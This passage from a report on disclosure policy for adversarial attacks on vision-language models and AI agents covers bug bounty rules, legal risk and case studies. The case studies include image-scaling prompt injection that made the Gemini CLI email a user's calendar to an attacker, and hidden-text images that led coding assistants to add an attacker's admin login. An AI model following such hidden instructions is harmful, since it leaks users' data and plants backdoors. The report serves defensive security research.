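Public criticism can push a company to fix something it would rather ignore. Publicity also helps when it brings in people who can contribute to the repair. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing software flaws prompts programmers to improve the code. An army, by contrast, wouldn't publish the location of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

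Publishing an attack doesn't help a vendor who already knows about the problem and has no solution. Researchers have been publishing adversarial examples since 2013, and another demonstration that they exist will hardly surprise a company that sells vision-language models. A demonstration on the company's own product is more informative, but the researcher can send it to the company privately. The Glaze team, for example, received the findings about its tool before the public did.

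The argument for publishing is stronger when several parties share responsibility. An altered advertisement that hijacks an agent, for example, involves the developer of the model, the developer of the agent, the advertising network and the website. Each can reasonably claim that one of the others should deal with it. A researcher may not even know who all of them are, particularly if people run their own modified copies of an open agent. Publication informs all of them at once and makes it harder for any of them to claim ignorance, but it also informs attackers.

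### A break-even calculation

The following illustration is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Let $H$ be the harm if attackers have the method and nobody defends against it. Let $p$ be the chance that attackers find the method on their own, and $d$ the share of the harm that defenders can prevent once they know about the method.

If the researcher says nothing, harm occurs only if attackers find the method themselves, so the expected harm is $pH$. If the researcher publishes everything, attackers certainly have the method but defenders can respond, and the expected harm is $(1-d)H$. Publication is better when

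$$(1-d)H < pH, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > 1-p$$

A third option is to tell only the people who can repair the flaw. If they can do so alone, the expected harm is $p(1-d)H$, because attackers may not find the method and will face a defence if they do. In the table, $H$ is 100 and $p$ is 0.7, so publication is better than silence only if $d$ exceeds 0.3.

| Choice | Good defence ($d=0.5$) | Poor defence ($d=0.1$) |
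|---|---|---|
| Silence | 70 | 70 |
| Full publication | 50 | 90 |
| Private notice | 35 | 63 |

The probability $p$ that attackers find the method unaided is the same in both columns, yet publication reduces the harm in one and increases it in the other. The argument that attackers would find the method anyway is therefore not enough to justify publication, unless $p$ is so close to 1 that even a poor defence makes publication worthwhile.

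Private notice does less harm than either silence or publication, since $p(1-d)$ is smaller than both $p$ and $1-d$, provided that the people notified can prevent as much harm as everyone together could after publication. If they can prevent only 20% of it, because most of the protection has to come from other developers or from users who change their habits, the expected harm is $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 56$, which is worse than the 50 from publication with a good defence. In that column, private notice beats publication only if the people notified can prevent more than about 29% of the harm on their own. In the other column, it beats publication even if they do nothing, because the result is then the same as silence, which also beats publication there.

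The calculation also assumes that defenders never discover the flaw unaided. If they had a 60% chance of finding it, independently of the attackers, the expected harm from silence with a good defence would be $0.7 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.5) \times 100 = 49$, slightly less than from publication. So it matters whether the defender is a large company with its own researchers or someone running an open agent at home.

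$d$ should include only protection that the researcher's disclosure makes possible, so it is easy to overestimate. DiffPure, for example, removed most of AdvDiffVLM's successes in the laboratory, but it had been public since 2022, and a company could have installed it without knowing about AdvDiffVLM. The size of $H$ doesn't affect which choice is best, but it determines how much a mistake matters. If an attack is barely better than a fake bestseller badge, the choice makes little difference.

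### Finding, method, code and pictures

Researchers can limit what they release, when, and to whom, which Whittlestone and Ovadya treat as three separate decisions. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a release help different people. A new scientific idea is most useful to skilled attackers who couldn't quite have thought of it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since skilled ones can write their own after reading the paper. The table applies this reasoning to misleading pictures.

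| What the researcher releases | Attackers it helps most | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| The finding: which systems fail, and how often | Experts, who learn where to look | A warning and a reason to work on a defence |
| The method | People who can write the program themselves | An understanding of the cause |
| The code | People who can run a program but not write it | A way to test their own systems and check the claim |
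| Ready-made pictures | Anyone, if the pictures work on the intended target | Examples for testing a filter |

In the calculation above, publication gives every attacker the method. Withholding the code might leave some attackers without a working version. Suppose that a paper without code raises the chance that attackers have a working method from 0.7 to 0.8 instead of to 1, and that defenders, who lack a ready-made test, can prevent 45% of the harm instead of 50%. The expected harm is then $0.8 \times 0.55 \times 100 = 44$, compared with 50 for full publication. But if defenders could prevent less than 37.5% of the harm without the code, releasing it would be better.

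Researchers could first send the code for an attack on a hosted model to the company that runs it, because that company is the main defender and can test the model for everyone. The choice is harder for an attack on open models because the defenders are scattered, and many need the code to find out whether their own version is vulnerable. Publishing the code also gives it to attackers, who can download the same model and run the code on it.

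Withholding code probably also protects less than it did in 2019, because AI systems can help people turn a written method into a program. Le Mercier and colleagues used such systems to write and debug some of their code. An attacker would still need suitable hardware and enough knowledge to notice when the program doesn't work.

The danger of releasing finished pictures depends mainly on how well they transfer to other models. Pictures that Dai and colleagues made for one open model hijacked agents running on other open models in only 8% to 15% of tasks. Each was also made for a particular page and request, so someone who downloaded one could do little with it. AdvDiffVLM's pictures transfer better, as the tests on commercial systems showed. A large collection of them would give people with no technical skill something to try on any chatbot. A few examples at reduced size would be enough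 to show a paper's readers what the pictures look like, and the researchers could send the originals to companies that want to test their products.

Partial release was already common in 2019, when Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few researchers always release complete, working systems, and that their reasons for holding back are often practical or commercial. By contrast, most of the papers on attacking vision-language models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey came with code. In their statements, Guo and colleagues and Dai and colleagues describe how criminals could misuse the attack, but don't explain why they released the code as well as the paper.

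## Disclosure rules for flaws in AI systems

A researcher who wants to warn a company before publishing an attack needs to know who will accept the report, how long to wait and whether the company might sue. The disclosure rules for ordinary software usually cover these questions, but they are much less suited to images that mislead a model. The leading AI companies' bug bounty programmes mostly exclude such images or don't mention them.

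### The procedure for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds that a web browser lets a stranger run code on the user's computer when it opens a certain file. Coordinated disclosure then takes roughly these steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the browser's maker enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, finds its cause and judges how serious it is.
3. The maker prepares a patch while both sides keep the details to themselves.
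4. The maker releases the patch, and both sides publish on a date they have agreed.
5. Users install the patch.

If the flaw affects several makers, or one of them doesn't reply, a coordinator can pass on the report and help set the disclosure date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University does this work in the United States.

Most published flaws also get a CVE identifier, a public serial number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains why these identifiers matter. US rules require federal agencies to patch known flaws, and in practice "known" means listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Commercial scanners detect which version of a program a computer is running, then look up the CVE identifiers attached to that version. Security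 teams can therefore easily overlook a flaw that has no identifier.

When a flaw has no patch, or the patch isn't practical to install, security teams use a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. For example, they may restrict a vulnerable file-sharing service to a trusted local network.

### CERT/CC note VU#425163

In March 2020 CERT/CC published a note, numbered VU#425163, that treats adversarial examples as a vulnerability. The note covers classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error $L$ as small as possible:

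$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; L\big(f(\theta,x),\,y\big)$$

Finding the exact minimum usually takes too much computation, so training stops at a good approximation, $\hat\theta$. CERT/CC defines the flaw as the possibility of finding, for a picture $x$ that the network labels $y$, another picture $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat\theta,x') = y'$$

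where $y'$ is a label the attacker chose. The note describes $\epsilon$ as arbitrary, which claims too much if it means "as small as you like". A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so around almost every picture there is some distance within which the label can't change. The claim is sound for changes that are merely small.

This definition also leaves out unrestricted adversarial examples, which need no original $x$. CERT/CC gives a broader description in plain language, warning that an attacker who can interact with this kind of system can always fool it with enough effort, ranging from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines.

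CERT/CC knew of no practical solution, but it recommended training on adversarial examples and adding other protections around the model. It also warned that cleaning the input doesn't work against attackers who know about the cleaning. Later tests of DiffPure, an input-cleaning filter, partly support this warning, since adaptive attacks weakened the filter but didn't make it useless.

CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note doesn't concern a particular product. The note's severity score is 0, with every component left blank. Spring and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the note, tried to fill in the blanks using CVSS, the usual scale from 0 to 10. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case. In this case, an attacker can automate the attack and carry it out over the internet, without an account or any action by the user. A misled network can make the system around it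 do something dangerous, such as steer a car into another lane. The resulting score is 10.0, the maximum, even if no confidential data leaks.

Spring and colleagues suspect that the CVSS scale is at fault here, and the scores for other cases support them. By the same formula, the car would score 8.7 if the attack were difficult to carry out. A photo-tagging service in which a wrong label does limited harm would score 5.3. The severity depends on what the product does with the label, and that can't be specified in a note about an algorithm. CVSS also rates the difficulty of an attack only as low or high, so an attack that succeeds 20% of the time may get the same score as one that succeeds 90% of the time.

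VU#425163 has no CVE identifier, and it's hard to see what one would achieve. An identifier normally belongs to a flaw that someone can fix independently of others. If the flaw is in an algorithm, every product that uses the algorithm shares the identifier. MD5, an old method of computing digital fingerprints for files, received an identifier for such a flaw, but programmers could replace MD5 with something better. They have no equally accurate replacement for neural networks trained by gradient descent, so a scanner that looked for this identifier would flag almost every AI product and wouldn't help the owner decide which to fix first.

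Spring and colleagues are more optimistic and think identifiers could at least start a conversation between the researchers who find such attacks and the engineers who run the systems. They expect the researchers to be confused at first, since the attacks have been public for years and nobody keeps a list of which products use which algorithms. Some companies may refuse to help make one, saying their choice of algorithm is a trade secret.

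A weakness in a model can become a security problem when people start using the model for tasks that the weakness affects. Stickers on a stop sign posed no security problem for machine learning systems until people built self-driving cars. Similarly, a model's misreading of a product photo matters much more once people let agents shop for them.

### Whom to tell and when to stop waiting

An attack that transfers may affect products from several companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to report such an attack separately to each affected company. The request is sensible, but the researcher then has to wait for the slowest company before publishing. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to publication within 90 days, the chance that all five agree in that time is only about a third. A researcher who publishes when four have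 agreed exposes the fifth company's customers to the attack.

For open models, private notice reaches even fewer of the people who need it, because many copies are inside products the developer has never heard of.

The end of the waiting period is also harder to define. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw private until there is a solution or "sufficient mitigation", after which the two sides agree on a disclosure date. A browser maker reaches this point when the patch is ready, but with an adversarial image someone has to decide how far the attack's success rate must fall. A filter that cuts it from 90% to 15% may be sufficient for a chatbot that describes holiday photographs, but not for an agent that can spend money.

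OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), rewards reports of text that hijacks an agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves the security team from investigating chance results, but whether an attack meets it depends on which tests the researcher repeats. Suppose an altered advertisement hijacks an agent every time on one page and never on nine others. Its success rate is 100% if the researcher repeats the test on the first page, and 10% if the researcher tries all ten pages. The MIRAGE patches that produced the attacker's command on GPT-5.4 in 8.4% of tasks would fail the threshold if OpenAI counted across tasks, though some of them might pass individually.

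The number of trials also matters. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will, by chance, succeed at least half the time in 37% of ten-trial tests but in only about 3% of hundred-trial tests. Running a hundred trials is easy on a chatbot but a lot of work on an agent that takes several minutes per task.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept and pay for

Many companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. OpenAI's original programme covers conventional security flaws, and the company raised its rewards on 2 November 2026. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, a critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional finding could already earn $100,000 before the increase. The $172,000 figure in Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*,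 includes bonuses and comes from a hypothetical example that OpenAI gave.

Misleading pictures mostly don't qualify for these sums. OpenAI's earlier rules for this programme excluded problems with a model's behaviour unless they had an additional security effect that OpenAI could verify. It explained that such problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly, and that they often require substantial research. The newer safety programme relaxes this position for agents. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a sum, but a news report by Tom Quinn puts the top reward at $7,500.

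The table compares these two programmes with a third from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

| Programme | Misleading pictures | Jailbreaks | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Excluded unless they cause a verifiable security problem (earlier rules) | Excluded on the same terms | $100,000 before bonuses | OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days (earlier rules) |
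| OpenAI, safety | Not mentioned; covers "attacker text" that hijacks an agent | Excluded | $7,500 | No date in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Outside its subject | Universal jailbreaks only | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement in the 2025 round |
| Anthropic, security | Not mentioned; problems with a model's responses excluded | Excluded, but Anthropic accepts them by email | Depends on the flaw | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
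| Anthropic, model safety | Outside its subject | Universal jailbreaks only | $35,000 | With Anthropic's permission, even after a repair |

A universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI and Anthropic pay well for these, but only where they reveal information about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward in July from $25,000 to $50,000. In the earlier round, participants had to make the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety with a single prompt (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a test version of its latest model with the same safeguards as the public version.

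These programmes don't clearly cover all visual prompt injection. A picture that contains a written instruction probably counts as "attacker text" under OpenAI's safety programme, but it's less clear whether a pattern of pixels with no readable words does. A researcher could still report the attack under the programme's general category, which covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material. An agent that gives away a password would surely qualify, but one that chooses a slightly worse watch because of an altered photo might not, even if it happened to thousands of customers.

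OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix them. The second condition favours flaws that already fit the software procedure, such as an agent's parser accepting a command it should reject, because a researcher could suggest a specific change. If the flaw is that the model misreads altered pictures, the researcher could only suggest making the model more robust.

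Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly excludes adversarial testing of its models, and its public bounty rules, published in May 2026, exclude problems with model content and responses. Both documents also exclude widely publicised flaws for which no patch exists, subject to Anthropic's discretion. Read literally, that exclusion could cover every adversarial example since 2013. The bounty also allows only one reward for all flaws that share an underlying cause. This prevents a researcher from claiming a separate reward for each of a thousand altered pictures, but it could also lead Anthropic to treat a much more dangerous attack as a duplicate of an old one.

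Despite these exclusions, the companies do accept such reports. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and similar safety concerns in enough detail to reproduce them, and OpenAI provides a form for problems with model behaviour. But these channels offer no published reward and often no timetable. By contrast, Clubic reports an illustrative reward of $51,577 for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, almost seven times the top reward for hijacking an agent, although the victim may lose the same data. A researcher who works for money therefore has good reason to look for the software bug.

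#### Permission to publish

Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. However, its rules forbid researchers from revealing even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing that they may, and set no deadline for that confirmation. OpenAI previously aimed to give permission within 90 days, which was better for researchers, although it did not promise to do so.

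The companies keep more freedom for themselves when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* doesn't commit the company to strict timelines. It allows OpenAI to publish without permission if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't been diligent enough, or if publication is essential to protect users or the public interest. A researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to suggesting fixes where it can, which few people who report adversarial pictures can do.

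Even a flaw report that goes smoothly may leave no public record. OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes to users, not to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour from its CVE policy. If OpenAI quietly made a hosted model more resistant to altered pictures, a competitor whose model had the same weakness would hear of the fix only from the researcher or OpenAI.

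### Google and Microsoft

In October 2023, Google published criteria for reports about its AI products that included a category for adversarial perturbations. A report qualified if an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and gain from it. A wrong label that led to no plausible harm did not qualify. Under this test, an altered picture that gets past a malware or abuse filter is in scope, but one that only makes a chatbot describe a skateboarder who isn't there is not.

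In October 2025 Google opened a separate bounty program for AI products, with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. It focused on attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, and left jailbreaks and objectionable content to ordinary feedback channels. Its rules classify attacks by the harm they cause, regardless of whether the attacker used text or pixels, so they suit visual prompt injection better than OpenAI's wording does.

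Microsoft's published severity classification for AI systems lists "input perturbation", its term for adversarial examples, next to prompt injection. The classification shows researchers how serious Microsoft considers a flaw, while separate bounty rules set the payment. In 2025, Microsoft's bounty for the Copilot assistant paid between $250 and $30,000 and excluded prompt injections that affect only the person who writes them. That exclusion usually covers a jailbreak of one's own chatbot, but it does not cover an advertisement that hijacks someone else's agent.

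### Conference rules

Conferences influence what researchers disclose, because academics need their papers accepted. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that many leading AI conferences were starting to demand code and data. They also described Google's policy that year of reviewing research for possible abuse before sharing it. Google considered how the benefits compared with the harms, whether the work offered anything others couldn't already get, and what could reduce the risk.

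The main security conferences expect authors to contact vendors. In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy advised authors who find a vulnerability to protect affected users where possible, and said that 45 to 90 days' notice before publication was consistent with their ethical obligations. It reserved longer delays for exceptional situations. This period works well for flaws that a company can patch within three months. If there is no known patch, the company has time to add a filter or warn its customers, but the paper will probably appear before the flaw is fully fixed.

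USENIX Security, another leading conference, introduced an open-science policy for 2025 that instead favors sharing. Authors must share their code and data or explain why they can't, and they must discuss the ethics of the work. They can argue that attack code is too dangerous to release, but they have to convince reviewers who also want to check the results. An author short of time will probably upload the code rather than write the justification.

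NeurIPS replaced its early broader-impact statements with a checklist, which encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it. NeurIPS also asks authors what safeguards they have put in place if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators and language models. A short program that steers an existing image generator to produce adversarial pictures is neither a dataset nor a new model, so its authors could easily decide that the safeguards question doesn't apply to them.

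None of these rules makes a conference responsible for checking whether a vendor has repaired the flaw. Reviewers see the paper, and perhaps a sentence about disclosure, but not the correspondence with the vendor. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing the risk before the research begins, as ethics boards do in medicine. They acknowledge that this is difficult because much AI research develops general methods whose uses are hard to predict. For example, guidance for drawing corgis led to guidance for fooling a classifier.

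### Proposals for a common system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a more suitable procedure. Researchers would report flaws in general-purpose AI on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. In return, companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it might concern.

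The last proposal would help most with attack images that work on more than one model. The researcher would file one report, and the system would forward it to developers of similar models, agents and perhaps advertising networks. The system would also be a valuable target, because anyone who broke into it, or joined under false pretences, would receive unpublished attacks on many products. As in the earlier break-even illustration, private notice is worth more when its recipients can prevent more of the harm, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

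A standard form requires shared terms. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, provides terms for the attacker's goals and access to the model. A company that knows that making an attack image required white-box access to an open model, for instance, can judge more quickly whether its hosted product is at risk. Spring and colleagues criticised an early draft for not reconciling its vocabulary with NIST's own security glossary and for neglecting problems that arise only after deployment. The taxonomy classifies attacks but doesn't cover whom to notify or when to publish.

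MITRE's related list of general weakness types in software and hardware includes CWE-1039, which covers systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial inputs. This entry is useful for labelling a report but far too general to track a particular attack. Spring and colleagues compared the entry with a catalogue of eleven deliberate ways to make machine learning fail, and concluded that at least ten more entries were needed.

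European law has moved towards compulsory reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products, from 11 September 2026, to tell the authorities within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A laboratory attack doesn't trigger this duty. The company must also know that someone is exploiting the flaw, and earlier surveys found that many organisations couldn't detect attacks on their machine learning systems.

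### Legal risk in the United States

Researchers who test a deployed system may break the law or a contract, even if they mean well. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984. One provision prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Another prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program, information, code or command. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under both, and victims can sue.

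In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper for machine learning researchers, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) imagined a thief who alters the picture of a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. They thought prosecutors could argue that the picture was code that damaged the bank. The thief would probably also be charged with wire fraud. The argument about code might also apply to a sticker on a stop sign, if the sticker counts as code sent to a self-driving car.

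Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, considered a case closer to ordinary research, in which a customer of an image-recognition service submits altered pictures and sees only the answers, not the model's internals. They concluded that liability was unlikely under either provision. The customer doesn't bypass a technical barrier, and the service's terms, which they modelled on Google's, don't forbid the test. The law defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, and the service works as well after giving a wrong answer as it did before.

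The 2020 analysis is more convincing on damage, because it applies the statute's definition and doesn't treat a financial loss as damage to a computer. It is also somewhat reassuring for researchers who prepare pictures on open models and then submit a few to a commercial chatbot, as Guo and colleagues did. Agents are a harder case because a picture that makes one delete a folder or copy a private key does impair a computer, so researchers should run such tests only on machines whose owners have agreed.

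Building a stand-in by querying a commercial model carries more risk. Terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering, and in 2020 US courts disagreed about whether breaking such terms could be a crime. In four federal appeal regions, a user could exceed authorised access by using a system for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching an agreement. In three others, including those covering California and New York, a user exceeded it only by getting past a barrier to off-limits information. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrower reading.

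In June 2021, the US Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use that part of the database, whatever his motive. For researchers, the ruling removed much of the risk that a bad purpose alone would make permitted queries a crime. The court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can also come from a contract.

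In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. This is an internal policy, so it doesn't stop companies from suing or bind state prosecutors. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing for biased or offensive output.

The 2018 paper argues that a stand-in rebuilt from a model's answers probably doesn't infringe copyright, because copyright protects the code and not what it does. Extracting training pictures is riskier, because copyright protects pictures, though not facts. A separate US law prohibits bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. Regulators have exempted good-faith security research from it, but in October 2024 they declined to add an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. A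 claim under this law is hard to sustain against most tests with misleading pictures, because they only send a picture to a model that accepts pictures.

### Safe harbour and its limits

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer one. Under its earlier bounty rules, OpenAI extended the promise to research on model behaviour, though it paid no reward for that research. This suited anyone testing altered pictures, who needs protection from a lawsuit more than a small payment.

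Anthropic's promise is less clear on this point. It covers good-faith research that follows the company's policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. A researcher could argue that the company invites reports about jailbreaks and similar concerns and therefore accepts the testing needed to find them. But Anthropic decides in its "sole determination" whether the researcher qualifies, so someone planning a large study would be wise to get written permission first.

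Researchers also lose the protection of Anthropic's safe harbour if they publish too early, because it requires them to follow the policy, including the rule about waiting for written confirmation. If the company never confirms, a researcher must either stay silent or lose that protection. A fixed deadline after which researchers could publish without losing protection would solve this problem and place little burden on a company that deals with reports promptly.

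A company can't make promises on behalf of others, so the advertising network or website that carries an altered advertisement could still object to the test or sue over it. Real customers might also see the advertisement. Swapping the picture inside the researchers' own browser, as Han and colleagues did, is a good model for both legal and ethical reasons.

Another legal question for companies that sell AI products is who pays when an adversarial picture causes an accident. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues could find no accepted standard of care for judging the maker of a drone misled by an attack. Responsibility was also hard to assign, because such a product may combine a university's model with open-source software and a commercial cloud service. They urged researchers to help by comparing attacks and defences on common tests. Publishing an attack may weaken a company's defence in court,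 because the company can less easily argue that a weakness was unforeseeable when anyone could have read about it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access to a computer system where the offender gets past a security measure, though they may exempt minor cases. Sending an altered picture to a chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't fit this description well. The directive also covers serious interference with a system, which could include an attack that disables an agent or floods a service with queries. National laws can be stricter, so the legal risk varies between countries.

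The EU's later NIS2 directive requires each member state to appoint a coordinator for disclosure. The coordinator can contact companies on a researcher's behalf and help negotiate a disclosure date, including when a flaw affects several countries. This helps when many vendors are involved, but it doesn't guarantee that people who report flaws won't be prosecuted. Belgium went further in 2023 and gave legal protection to researchers who meet certain conditions when they report flaws.

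In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access even if nobody bypasses a security measure or causes damage. As passed, the Act contained no defence for good-faith research. British researchers therefore depend heavily on permission, so the exact wording of a company's safe harbour matters more than it would in a country with a statutory defence.

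## What happened when researchers reported attacks

Disclosure rules describe what researchers and companies should do when someone finds an attack, but few public accounts describe what they did. The account with the clearest outcome involves no commercial product.

### Thirteen defences and twelve replies

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen published methods for making models resist adversarial examples. Leading machine learning conferences had accepted all thirteen papers, and almost all included tests against an attacker who knew about the defence. Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence using only well-known techniques, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

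One of the defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to a picture then made the output jump erratically, so attackers could no longer rely on the gradient to find changes that would fool the network. But such changes still existed, and Tramèr and colleagues report that methods designed for black-box access sometimes work better when gradients are hard to use.

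Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to all thirteen teams and offered to share code or altered pictures so the teams could check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth never answered. The researchers then released the code for every attack.

This notice served mainly to catch mistakes. The defences were research proposals, so there were probably few users to protect while someone prepared a patch, and the problem to correct was the claim in each paper. Carlini's group later did much the same with Glaze, sending the developers a draft to check. Twelve replies out of thirteen is a high rate, but academics have a strong reason to answer when their published results are in question, so it doesn't predict how a company will treat a report about its product.

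### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which described pictures that look harmless at full size but contain a readable instruction once shrunk. The company's researchers made the attack work on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, the developer platform Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI product from another company.

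The attack exploits the way software combines pixels. To reduce a picture to a quarter of its width and height, a program turns every block of 16 pixels into one. In general, each new pixel value $y$ is a weighted sum of old ones:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

If a few pixels have much larger weights $w_i$ than the rest, changing them alters the small picture a lot and the large one only a little. The attack doesn't use a diffusion model or require access to the AI model's internals, but the attacker must know how the product shrinks pictures. Trail of Bits worked this out by submitting test patterns to each system.

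In the main demonstration, a user uploaded such a picture to the Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's model. The program was connected to the automation service Zapier, and a setting let it act without asking the user. The hidden instruction made it send data from the user's calendar to an attacker's email address. The Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user could not see the instruction.

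Trail of Bits lists its image-scaling attack under "Disclosure" on its website, in an entry that names Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. This suggests that it told the companies, but neither the entry nor the original post gives a date. Neither the post nor SecurityWeek's news report, *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, covers Google's response, so these accounts don't show whether Google fixed anything or how long it took.

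Along with its explanation, Trail of Bits released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that makes such pictures for three common shrinking methods. The company also advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, to show users the exact image the model will receive, and to require confirmation before sensitive actions. Developers can follow this advice without the tool. The tool lets them test their own products, which matters because Trail of Bits believes many more products are affected, but it also saves an attacker most of the programming.

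A later paper, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), may not show that the weakness survived. Zeeshan and Satti attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with pictures designed to change meaning when shrunk, and don't mention notifying Google. They compared several shrinking methods, which a customer can't choose inside Google's service, so they may have shrunk the pictures themselves. If they did, the test would have bypassed any repair Google had made to its own image handling. Their figures are also inconsistent. They give a success rate of 84.5% in the abstract but 87% to 91% in the results. One version of the attack took an average of 23 rounds per picture, and each round queries the model, yet they count only about 12 queries per picture.

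### InkJect

IT-Online reports that the company DeepKeep found a weakness, which it calls InkJect, in two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini). When used as coding assistants, the models can follow instructions hidden in pictures. The attacker puts such a picture in a public code repository and waits for a developer to ask an assistant to use that repository. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website, but the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use.

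The methods of hiding the text are crude. Some pictures contain white text on a white background. In others, the text is distorted enough to defeat scanning software, but the model can still read it. Simple tricks on phishing pages were likewise enough to confuse a commercial detector.

DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, and its chief technology officer presented the finding as a sign that businesses need purpose-built security. The finding could still be right, since hidden text is a plausible way to mislead a coding assistant. But IT-Online's account gives no success rates or number of trials, so readers can't tell whether the unwanted login system appeared in most tests or only one. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026), an aggregator page that first recorded the story on 1 July, lists the press-release service PR Newswire among its sources, so several news reports may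 rest on a single announcement.

According to IT-Online, DeepKeep disclosed the weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic. The account doesn't include the date of the report, any reply or any fix. No public reply from either company has been found, though one may exist.

A company would have trouble fixing this weakness with a text filter alone, because software that checks the words in a picture for commands will miss words that only the model can read. Restricting what the assistant may do in response to a file's contents would probably help more. So would having a developer review the code before using it, since an unrequested login system is much easier to notice than white text on a white background.

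### A report with a proposed remedy

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) contains the most detailed statement about notifying companies. It presents an attack that splits harmful visual content across several images. The researchers reported the attack through official channels to OpenAI and Google, whose commercial models they had tested. They offered the technical details, the results and a remedy based on further training. They proposed a waiting period of about 90 days, ending when a conference's proceedings were published, and were willing to change the date if the companies asked.

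The researchers decided to withhold the attack code however the companies responded. This is a stronger safeguard than those offered with AdvDiffVLM and MIRAGE, which both came with code. They argue that the weakness already exists in deployed products and that silence would only delay work on defences. When they revised the paper, they were still waiting for the companies to respond.

That revision was already public, so the waiting period mainly delays formal publication and doesn't keep the idea from attackers. The researchers also withheld the code, which limits who can use the attack. The researchers' remedy depends on the companies, because only they can retrain their closed models. A smaller company that builds a product on GPT or Gemini can only add checks around the model while it waits for retraining.

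### Diffusion-made attacks on commercial models

A search found no case in which researchers made an attack with a diffusion model, tested it on a commercial model and are known to have told the company that made the model. Such cases may well exist, because the search was narrow and researchers can notify a company without mentioning it in their paper.

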